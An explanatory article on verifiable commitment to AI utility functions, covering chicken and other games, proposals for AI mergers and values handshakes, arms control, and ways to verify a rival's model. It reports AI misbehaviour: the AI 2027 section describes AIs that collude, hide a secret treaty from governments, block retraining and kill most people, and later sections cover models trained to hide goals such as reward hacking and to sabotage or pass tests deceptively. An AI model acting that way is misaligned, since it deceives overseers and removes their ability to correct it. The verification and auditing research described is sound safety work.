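# Verifiable commitment to utility functions among AI systems, and how it can be used for threats in games of chicken

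## What are a utility function, a commitment and a game of chicken?

A verifiable commitment to a utility function lets one party check, without taking anyone's word for it, what goals another party's AI system pursues and whether those goals will stay fixed. Researchers have proposed such commitments as a way for rival AI systems, or the companies and states behind them, to cooperate when they would otherwise have no reason to trust each other. An agent can also use such a commitment to coerce a rival. If it proves that it has adopted the goal of never yielding, the rival must either yield or accept a collision, a situation that game theorists model as the game of chicken.

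Game theory studies situations in which an agent's best choice depends on what other agents will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a traveller who can cross a river by a safe bridge, a bridge under falling rocks or a bridge full of cobras. Alone, the traveller takes the safe bridge. But if an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge is the obvious place for an ambush, so the best choice depends on which bridge the pursuer expects the traveller to take.

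### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Between gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an AI negotiates a supply contract for a company. The company is the AI's principal, meaning the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts. The AI's utility function assigns 10 to winning the whole contract, 6 to winning half of it and 0 to winning nothing. The AI can take a certain half or hold out for the whole and risk getting nothing. If holding out has a 50 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the AI settles for half. If the chance is 70 per cent, holding out is worth 7, so the AI holds out.

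The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes a standard model in which an action is rational if no other available action has higher expected utility, given the agent's beliefs and desires. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that theorists often read this as a requirement to take the right means to one's ends, whatever those ends may be. The ends need not be selfish, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes money, winning and feeling guilt among the consequences that players may care about. An AI can be rational in this sense whether its utility function rewards planting trees or never backing down.

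The scale of the numbers is arbitrary. If we double every number in the contract example and add 3, the certain half is worth 15 and the even gamble is worth 13, so the AI makes the same choice. For the same reason, two agents who each get a utility of 5 do not necessarily gain equally, which complicates any plan to add their utility functions together.

### What an agent can commit to

A commitment is a step that binds an agent's later choices by removing options or changing what it wants. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) calls devices that remove options "hard" and devices that alter incentives "soft". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cortez landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships in view of the Aztecs. This was a hard device because his soldiers could no longer retreat.

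*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an example of a soft device. A man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Announcing a limit of $16,000 does little good if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. To prove this to the seller, he only needs to show him the bet.

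An AI agent could commit to an action, a program or a utility function. Committing to an action settles one choice in advance, whatever anyone else does, as burning the ships did.

A player that commits to a program commits to a rule for responding to others. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's source code before it acts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) quotes a two-line program by McAfee, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and a player who switches to a different program makes the other defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the need for an exact match is a weakness, because two programs that would behave identically but differ by a single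 comment line will defect against each other.

McAfee's program is a conditional commitment, meaning that its content depends on what the other party has committed to. Dafoe and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any commitment that depends on others' actions or on events. They think conditional commitments can achieve more than unconditional ones but are much harder for an agent to construct alone, probably because the agent must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

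An agent that binds itself to a utility function fixes its goals but leaves its actions open. It still takes whichever action scores highest under that function. The closest human example is the house-buyer's bet, because the buyer can still pay any price, but the bet changes what doing so would cost him. Unlike burning a ship, this kind of commitment can guide the agent in situations that nobody listed beforehand. It is also harder to check. A watching army can see a fire, and a programmer can read two lines of code, but predicting an agent from its utility function also requires knowing what the agent believes and whether it really acts on that function.

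Software may be able to make commitments that people cannot. People can't reliably forget on purpose, for example, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of hazards that arise when many AI systems interact, gives the example of an AI system that binds itself to erase any private information another party reveals to it.

### Credibility, promises and threats

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not turn a decisive AI-enabled advantage against them. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the committing party will uphold. Under this definition, a successful bluff is credible although it binds nobody, while a secret vow is not credible even if it binds its maker. A commitment is verifiable if the other party can check it without trusting the committing party's word.

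Schelling thought that a player who makes a commitment the other side cannot see and understand gives up flexibility for nothing. The teaching chapter *Strategic moves and commitment* adds that a commitment must be irreversible, because a player who can undo it is still in the original game.

A promise offers a benefit in return for compliance. A threat is an announced intention to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying it out would also harm the threatener. With both, the speaker may prefer not to follow through when the time comes. *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. After bad service, the customer's payoff is −1 for complaining and 1 for letting the matter drop. The company can foresee that the customer will let it drop, so it ignores the threat and provides bad service, which is worth 2 to it, rather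 than good service, which is worth 1.

Schelling distinguished threats of this kind from mere reports of one's incentives. A state that announces it will fight if attacked may only be describing what it would want to do anyway. The harder case is a threat to do something the threatener has no incentive to do, either before the event or after it. The threatener still has a reason to bind itself, because if the threat works, it only has to make the threat believable and never has to carry it out. Threats differ in this way from promises, which have to be kept when they work.

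Extortion means gaining a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would have no reason to cause if it couldn't gain one. The threatener often needs to make a believable promise too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

### The game of chicken

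Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. More generally, it is a two-player game in which each player does best by daring while the other swerves, and both do worst if both dare, an outcome called the crash. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to chicken, and biologists use the same game, which they call hawk–dove, to study animals that fight over a resource.

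In each cell below, the row player's utility comes first.

| | Column player dares | Column player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Row player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The numbers in this table come from a slightly larger game in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). In that game, the column player has a third action, Concede, which earns that player 0 whatever the row player does. Swerving earns the column player 1 or 3, depending on the row player's action. Swerving therefore strictly dominates conceding, meaning that it does better against every action of the other player. If we assume that nobody plays a strictly dominated action, Concede can be removed, which leaves this table.

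A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Checking the cells one at a time finds two such outcomes:

- If both dare, either player could swerve and move from −9 to 1, so the crash is not an equilibrium.
- If both swerve, either could dare and move from 3 to 5, so mutual swerving is not one either.
- If one dares and the other swerves, the darer would fall from 5 to 3 by swerving, and the swerver from 1 to −9 by daring. Neither gains by a change, so this is an equilibrium, and because either player may be the darer there are two of them.

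Theorists call these the pure equilibria, since each player takes one action for certain. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the column player dares. The row player then expects:

- from daring, −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*;
- from swerving, 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

The row player would always take the action with the higher expected utility, so choosing at random makes sense only when the two are equal. Setting 5 − 14*p* = 3 − 2*p* gives 12*p* = 2, so *p* = 1/6. The game is symmetric, so the row player must also dare with probability 1/6 to keep the column player indifferent. Substituting 1/6 into either expression gives each player an expected utility of 8/3, or about 2.67.

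Because the players choose independently, they crash with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or just under 3 per cent. Exactly one of them dares with probability 10/36, and both swerve with probability 25/36. Players dare less often when a crash is worse. If a crash is worth −97 instead of −9, each player dares with probability 1/50, and they crash with probability 1/2,500.

The figure of 1/6 is also a threshold. A player does better to swerve if it thinks the chance that its rival will dare is above 1/6, and better to dare if it thinks the chance is below 1/6. Each player's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and the table alone gives no reason to favour one player's expectations over the other's.

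If a fair coin decides who dares, each player expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, which beats the 2.67 of the mixed equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain why the players may still turn this deal down. Each may expect to dare while the other swerves, and a player who expects 5 will not accept 3. The players may also misrepresent what they expect, since each can strengthen its bargaining position by claiming to be confident that the other will yield.

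Chicken differs from the best-known cooperation problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. The players can also agree on their disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails, because theorists generally accept mutual defection as the default. Chicken has no such agreed default. Every other outcome is a Pareto improvement on the crash, but moving between those other outcomes never is, because one player gains and the other loses.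 Both players would rather yield than crash, but they have to settle which of them yields.

A binding commitment can change the result in either game. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that unenforced promises don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player still does better by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues show that one player can solve it by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. In chicken, if one player proves that it will dare, its rival gets −9 by daring too and 1 by giving way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it supports threats as well as trust. Why does proof of an agent's goals help both cooperation and coercion, and can rivals get the cooperation without the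 coercion?

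## Why would rivals want to prove what their AI pursues?

Two companies that make a deal can usually count on a court to enforce it. Two AI systems in different countries, or two states racing to build such systems, may have no court that both would obey, so each has to worry that the other will break the deal once that becomes advantageous. They could do without a court if each could check the other's goals, or if both could hand control to a single AI whose goals they had agreed on. Since 2008, writers on AI have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in who does the checking, what they check and when.

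### Merging instead of trading

The computer engineer Wei Dai made an early proposal in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to a mailing list about advanced AI. The post begins with two companies that want to cooperate, either by trading or by merging. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, which are the losses a firm suffers when its managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

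Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them much better. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The successor would have no private interests, so the agency costs would not recur as they do in a company.

The weights in this merged utility function can determine which plan the successor carries out. Suppose the first AI assigns 10 to plan X and 4 to plan Y, while the second assigns 2 to X and 9 to Y. With equal weights, X scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and Y scores 6.5, so the successor carries out Y. With weights of 0.6 for the first AI and 0.4 for the second, X scores 6.8 and Y scores 6, so it carries out X.

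In this proposal, the two original AIs verify the successor's utility function once, while they are building it. Dai remarked that this seems much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. He didn't explain why, but one reason is that the other party did not see the existing AI's hardware being assembled, so that AI could display one program and run another. With a new machine, both parties can inspect every part as it goes in. It is harder to say whether they could tell from the parts what the machine would pursue, because that depends on how well anyone can read goals from an AI's internals.

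Dai concluded that if merging is better than trading for any two AIs, a whole society of them might merge voluntarily into a "singleton", a single agent without rivals. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might get the same benefit if each adopted a common utility function and a trusted third party verified the change. Dai suspected that this second process would stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to check them.

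### When rational AIs reject a rational successor

Less than two months later, Dai found a problem with his own proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half of the universe each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

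To see why the merger fails, suppose a war would leave each AI with a 30 per cent chance of reaching its goal. A successor in control of everything would have a 90 per cent chance of success if it pursued the paperclip goal and an 88 per cent chance if it pursued the staple goal instead. If the successor simply adds the two utility functions together, paperclips score 0.90 and staples score 0.88, so it makes paperclips and the staple AI gets nothing. The staple AI can work this out beforehand and would rather take its 30 per cent chance in a war.

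Different weights don't help. If the staple goal gets a little more weight, the successor makes only staples and the paperclip AI refuses. The successor is indifferent at exactly one weighting (about 0.494 on paperclips), but it then has no reason to treat the two goals evenly.

Both AIs would accept a successor that tossed a fair coin and then pursued whichever goal won. The paperclip AI's chance would be 0.5 × 0.90 = 45 per cent and the staple AI's would be 44 per cent, both well above 30 per cent. But a successor that insists on tossing the coin must prefer the toss both to certainly making paperclips and to certainly making staples. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the toss scores 0.89, the average of 0.90 and 0.88, and an average can't be higher than both numbers. Two AIs that obey the theory would therefore reject a successor that also obeys it and accept one that doesn't.

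Dai's second example produces the same result from a difference in beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe and may try combinations at $1 each. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent confident that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting alone, each would try its own guess, because it values that at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45. It would value a try at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so neither agrees to merge.

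Dai concluded from these cases that standard decision theory, developed for individuals, may not suit AIs that have to represent the interests and beliefs of a group. A less drastic remedy for the paperclip case is to toss the coin before building the successor. The AIs then build an ordinary paperclip maximiser or an ordinary staple maximiser, depending on how the coin lands, and neither machine breaks any rule of rationality. But the loser of the toss will want to back out, so each AI would have to bind itself, in a way the other can check, before the coin lands.

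### Joint construction

In 2009 Dai described more fully how a merger might work. He adapted a procedure by Tim Freeman for proving to a stranger what source code one runs. In Freeman's procedure, an AI agrees to let a new machine replace it, and the other party watches the construction to make sure that the machine runs the stated code. The old AI then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down. Dai changed the ending so that both AIs shut down and hand their resources to the same machine. He named the technology "secure joint construction". It has three steps:

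1. One AI proposes a decision procedure for the joint machine, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
2. They build the machine together, and each monitors the work to ensure that the machine really implements what they agreed.
3. Each transfers its resources to the machine and shuts down.

An AI might cheat at the last step by keeping its own resources while its rival hands everything over. Dai proposed building a fallback into the machine that receives the resources. If only one AI transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both transfer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the machine could cooperate for both AIs if both have transferred and defect otherwise. An AI that holds back then faces a defector and gets at most 1, compared with 3 if it goes through with the deal.

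Dai conjectured that AIs could reach exactly the same agreements through joint construction as they could by reading each other's source code, as in program games. He thought joint construction was simpler to reason about because only one machine remains after the merger.

Others who discussed the idea with Dai raised practical doubts. One AI might not be able to tell whether the other had handed over everything, because allies or subordinate systems still loyal to the old AI might stay behind. Some assets, such as privileges and obligations towards third parties, can't easily be divided or transferred. Two AIs that are far apart may be unable to build anything together. Dai agreed that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist. His argument is therefore about what AIs could agree to if they had it, and gives no evidence that they will.

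Another critic objected that the scheme did nothing to make bargaining easier, because the two AIs would still have to agree on what the joint machine should do. Dai accepted this too. He said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining, since the machine would carry out whatever agreement the AIs reached. By then he had also given up the plain weighted average of his first post. He now preferred a solution from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who can make binding agreements might divide the gains, because only such a solution gives each AI enough reason to join.

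### Values handshakes

In 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the merger with two AIs, one built by humans whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and one built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy whose goal is to fill it with thumbtacks. If the AIs fought, both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The loser might disappear entirely, or destroy everything out of spite or strategy, and the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party. Fighting also seems pointless if both can predict who would win. So they make a values handshake, in which both rewrite themselves as copies of one agreed successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in proportion to each side's chance of winning the war.

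Alexander's example had odds of 60 to 40. Suppose the universe holds 100 units of resources, each AI values only the units devoted to its own product, and a war would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80.

| | Paperclip AI expects | Thumbtack AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| **War** | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| **Handshake with a 60/40 mix** | 60 | 40 |

Both AIs do better under the handshake because it saves the 20 units that war would have destroyed. If war destroyed nothing, they would expect 60 and 40 units either way, and the handshake would only remove their risk.

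The AIs could also save the 20 units by signing a peace treaty and dividing the territory. Alexander thought a merger would be better still, because a single agent can put each resource to its best use. Suppose 50 of the 100 units are a metal that yields two paperclips or one thumbtack per unit, and the other 50 are a metal that yields one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the AIs split each metal 60/40 and never trade, they make 90 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. A merged AI that keeps the same 3:2 ratio of paperclips to thumbtacks can use all of the first metal for paperclips and divide the second between the two products. It makes 112.5 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks, 25 per cent more of each. A merged AI would also present a united front to any third party.

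The scheme has a gap, which Dai had found ten years earlier. Giving the successor a utility function with 60/40 *weights* doesn't necessarily make it produce a 60/40 *mix* of products. If it gets 0.6 for each unit of paperclips and 0.4 for each unit of thumbtacks, it scores 60 by making 100 units of paperclips and only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 by making the promised mix. It therefore makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI, which could have expected 32 from a war, should never have agreed. The weights do produce the mix if each AI values extra units less as it gets more of them. For instance, if utility is the logarithm of the number of units, the successor maximises 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(100 − *x*), where *x* is the number of paperclip units, by choosing *x* = 60. So whether the handshake produces the promised mix depends on the shape of the utility functions as well as on the odds.

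Each AI in Alexander's story rewrites its own code, so each would have to check, at the moment of the rewrite, that the other had really done the same, since whichever rewrites first is exposed. Alexander set this problem aside by considering superintelligences that already trust each other. He also assumed that both would know and agree on the odds of victory, although rivals often go to war because they disagree about those odds. The handshake was one step in a longer argument. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page about Alexander's post, describes the post's subject as cooperation across possible worlds and points out that he published it on 1 April, which gave him plausible deniability.

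### Rivals with human principals

Paperclip and thumbtack maximisers have only themselves to satisfy, but the rivals in most discussions of AI policy are states or companies that want to know what is happening in each other's laboratories. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked whether countries could regulate the development of machines as capable as skilled humans, or whether competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, as some people thought the record of nuclear non-proliferation suggested. The abstract compares such software with nuclear weapons but does not mention inspecting an AI's goals.

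In a later extended abstract that is more specific about verification, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states would gain more from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, because a state that led by a few months might use its AI to speed up research so much that it could safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. But control would also be harder, because nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. To verify a treaty, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers very intrusively throughout each country. Punishment would also be less of a deterrent, because a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion (rapid progress in which AIs design better AIs) might be strong enough to ignore any sanctions.

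In this account, human inspectors must check what people and machines are doing for as long as the treaty lasts, but nobody examines what an AI pursues. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might make the problem easier. If such systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else. But a rival state would have little reason to welcome enforcement by whoever is ahead unless it could check what the enforcing AI pursued.

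A jointly designed AI would meet that objection. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025, describes one. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, as they develop superintelligence. In both of its endings, the two countries' AIs design a common successor named Consensus-1.

In the ending where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, ordinary verification fails first. In June 2028, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is probably pursuing goals of its own. They offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline. The Americans then supply tests for the Chinese to run in their own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, and the Americans reply that it may have sabotaged the tests. Dai had hoped to avoid this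 difficulty. An existing AI runs on its owner's hardware, and neither a refused inspection nor a passed test establishes what it is pursuing.

A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches the American model, Safer-4, and admits that it doesn't care about China at all. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their relative power, with most going to Safer-4. Since neither trusts the other, they design Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty even against later orders or attempts to retrain it, and they design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The public hears of a different, more palatable treaty, which the same chips enforce. Over several months, the two countries replace their old chips in step, under international monitoring.

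In an appendix, *AI 2027* separates two tasks in this plan: giving the successor the agreed goals, and making sure that both countries replace their chips. It argues that the first is impossible today but will become easy once somebody has worked out how to give a superintelligence any chosen set of goals, because a treaty can then take the place of a company's specification. For the second, suppose that each country has 100 units of computing power and one defects after replacing 30. It still controls 70 units, but it faces its rival's 100 and its own 30 replaced units, which are bound to uphold the treaty. Secret data centres also become risky, because the country's own treaty-bound machines would hunt for them. The protection is weak at the start, when almost none of the chips are new, so the countries in the story can replace the most important ones first.

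The other ending has the same treaty, but OpenBrain never slows down, and both countries' AIs have goals that their makers did not intend. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs, although both governments believe it wants America and China to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone. The AIs could check each other's work on the design, but the governments could only monitor the replacement of the chips. The agents that build a successor may therefore be able to verify its goals even if their principals cannot. *AI 2027* is a story that can't show such a treaty would work, and it does not recommend either path. But it makes plain that a human rival would need to verify both the other side's conduct and the loyalty of its own negotiator.

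### Enforcement without terms

To avoid fighting, rivals have to choose among the outcomes that both would prefer to a fight, which is bargaining, and make sure that nobody cheats on the choice, which is enforcement. All of these schemes deal only with enforcement. A successor with known goals can enforce an agreement, but the rivals still have to settle its terms.

Chicken shows how much that leaves. Suppose the two players hand over to a merged AI that gives weight *w* to the row player's utility and 1 − *w* to the column player's. Using the payoffs from the chicken table, the AI's scores are:

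- 5*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 4*w* if only the row player dares;
- 3 if both swerve;
- 1*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 4*w* if only the column player dares;
- −9 if they crash.

The merged AI never chooses the crash, whatever the weights. With equal weights, however, the other three outcomes all score 3, so the AI has no reason to prefer one over the others. At *w* = 0.51 they score 3.04, 3 and 2.96, so the row player dares and gets 5 while the column player gets 1. At *w* = 0.49 the payoffs are swapped. Because a shift of 0.02 in the weights determines who gets 5 and who gets 1, each player has a strong motive to manipulate them.

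Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. If we double all of the row player's numbers, the merged AI's utility is 5.5 when only the row player dares, 4.5 when both swerve and 3.5 when only the column player dares, so it favours the row player. Alexander's rule of setting the weights by the odds of victory doesn't help here, because nobody wins in a crash.

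The fallback in Dai's joint machine works differently in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the machine defects against a player who holds back its resources, which that player would have expected without any deal. In chicken, suppose the players agree that both will swerve, but one then keeps its resources. If the machine responds by swerving, that player can dare and get 5, which is more than the 3 it would get by keeping to the deal. If the machine is certain to dare, the player gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, so it would have done better to keep to the deal. The machine therefore has to be built to dare, and to crash if the other player dares as well. A player who could build such a machine alone, and prove what it had built, would not need the deal, because it could demand that its rival swerve and get 5.

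## Can one party check what another party's AI pursues?

A player who builds a machine to dare in chicken gains nothing from it unless the other player believes what the machine will do. Suppose the row player announces that an AI now drives its car, and that this AI's utility function assigns 10 to daring and 0 to swerving. The column player would need to check three claims:

- The identity claim is that the program the row player has displayed is the one driving the car.
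- The objective claim is that this program really pursues daring, in the game itself as well as in tests.
- The no-bypass claim is that nothing outside the program undoes the commitment. The row player has no remote brake, no second AI that could take the wheel, and no plan to replace the program before the cars meet.

The stakes determine how sure the column player must be before giving way. With the payoffs in the chicken table, it should give way if the chance that the car will go straight is above 1/6. Suppose the column player thinks the identity claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, the objective claim is 60 per cent likely if the identity claim is true, and the no-bypass claim is 50 per cent likely if both are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27 per cent, so the column player should give way even if the car is certain to swerve in every other case.

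A merger requires much more confidence than a threat, so evidence about a rival's AI can be strong enough to make a threat work but far too weak to justify a merger. In the values handshake between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, the thumbtack AI expected 32 units of resources from a war and 40 from the merger. If a dishonest successor would leave it with nothing, it should merge only if the chance that the successor is honest is above 32/40, or 80 per cent.

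None of the main methods of checking supports all three claims on its own.

| Method | Identity | Objective | No bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | No | Only for simple programs | No |
| Watching joint construction | Yes | Only if the builders know how to set goals | Only for the machine they watch |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the chip is secure | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof of inference or training | Yes, for each computation proved | Indirectly, from the training data | No |
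| Interpretability | No | Some evidence | No |
| Behavioural tests | No | Some evidence | No |
| Trusted arbitrator | Yes, with enough access | Perhaps, if far more capable than the AI | Only as far as its access reaches |

### Proving which program is running

An AI can display one program and run another, so the source code it displays is evidence of what that program pursues, not of whether the AI is running it. McAfee's two-line program is easy to read. A large language model is much harder, because its code mostly tells the computer to multiply and add numbers, and its behaviour depends on billions of learned weights.

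Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as never swerving. Two parties can avoid this limit by using only programs simple enough that the property can be proved, but they then give up the abilities of a large model.

Joint construction settles the question of identity. Rivals who can't build a machine together could use hardware attestation, which checks identity from a distance. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs code without letting even the chip's owner alter it or look inside. Suppose Country A runs an AI on its own chips and Country B wants to know which model it is:

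1. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip and publishes a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can confirm a signature but can't forge one.
2. Country A puts the model's code and weights in one file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint. Country A gives the fingerprint to Country B and keeps the file secret.
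3. Country B sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, so that Country A can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip computes the fingerprint of the file it has actually loaded, adds Country B's number and signs both.
5. Country B checks the signature, the number and the fingerprint. If all three are right, the chip has loaded that file.

Fingerprinting a model is more useful when combined with a test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running a model in a trusted execution environment both when a rival evaluates it and when its owner uses it. Matching fingerprints would show that the owner had not submitted a harmless model for the test and then used a different one.

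The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model's goals. If Country A trains one model to divide gains fairly and another never to yield, their fingerprints are random-looking strings of the same length. Country B can tell from them that the files differ, but not which model was trained never to yield.

Attestation also depends on the chip's security. Scher and Thiergart warn that current AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Their main worry about chips that report their own location is that someone might extract the private key and fake the reports. Stealing the key would also defeat the five steps above, because Country A could then sign whatever fingerprint Country B expected.

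Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model) reduce this reliance on the chip. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights and supplies, with each answer, a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from that input. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true, so the weights stay secret.

A rival can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Freivalds' algorithm does this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of running a language model. Suppose the owner claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, each comparison has at least an even chance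 of exposing it. After 20 comparisons with fresh random columns, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing. The checker sees all three tables here. Zero-knowledge systems use further mathematics to hide them, but the owner has to do much more computing to produce the proof.

Such a proof covers only the computation that took place. If the model answers "swerve" when asked about a game of chicken, the proof shows that these weights gave that answer to that question. The same weights might give a different answer in a real game, or if the question were worded differently.

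A proof of training would show that a stated training program, run on stated data, produced the weights. This comes closer to revealing the AI's objective, because a rival could search the data for examples that reward daring. But the rival would still have to predict what goals a model acquires from its data, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a simpler alternative, in which a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared computations in a data centre that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of a country's declared computations are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen checks would all miss them is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A few hundred checks can therefore expose fairly small amounts of cheating, but the two sides first have to build a data centre that neither suspects of leaking its secrets.

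### Searching a trained model for hidden goals

Researchers use auditing games to study how well people can find a model's objective. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model that secretly pursued reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

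Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test with an AI as the investigator. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a stronger or a weaker method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

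The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI to write many openings for plain documents, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format. Some behaviours appear more easily this way because the model has learned to hide them mainly when it answers as an assistant.

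Interpretability tools, which read or alter the numbers a model computes internally, did less well. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the investigator's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse than chat alone. One tool pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, and overall success fell to 22.3 per cent because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases, the investigator failed to use a real clue that a tool had revealed. For example, when one model cheated on programming tests, a tool found internal features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

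Success depended heavily on how a model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training not to confess. A state that wanted to hide its AI's goals would presumably choose the training method that hid them best.

A rival's main difficulty is interpreting an audit that finds nothing. Suppose Country B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Country A's model has a hidden goal, and the audit finds a hidden goal 58 per cent of the time when there is one and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 0.21/0.71, or about 30 per cent. If the audit's detection rate is only 22.2 per cent, a clean result lowers it to 44 per cent. Both detection rates are generous to the auditor, because it had ten guesses and every model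 it examined had something to find.

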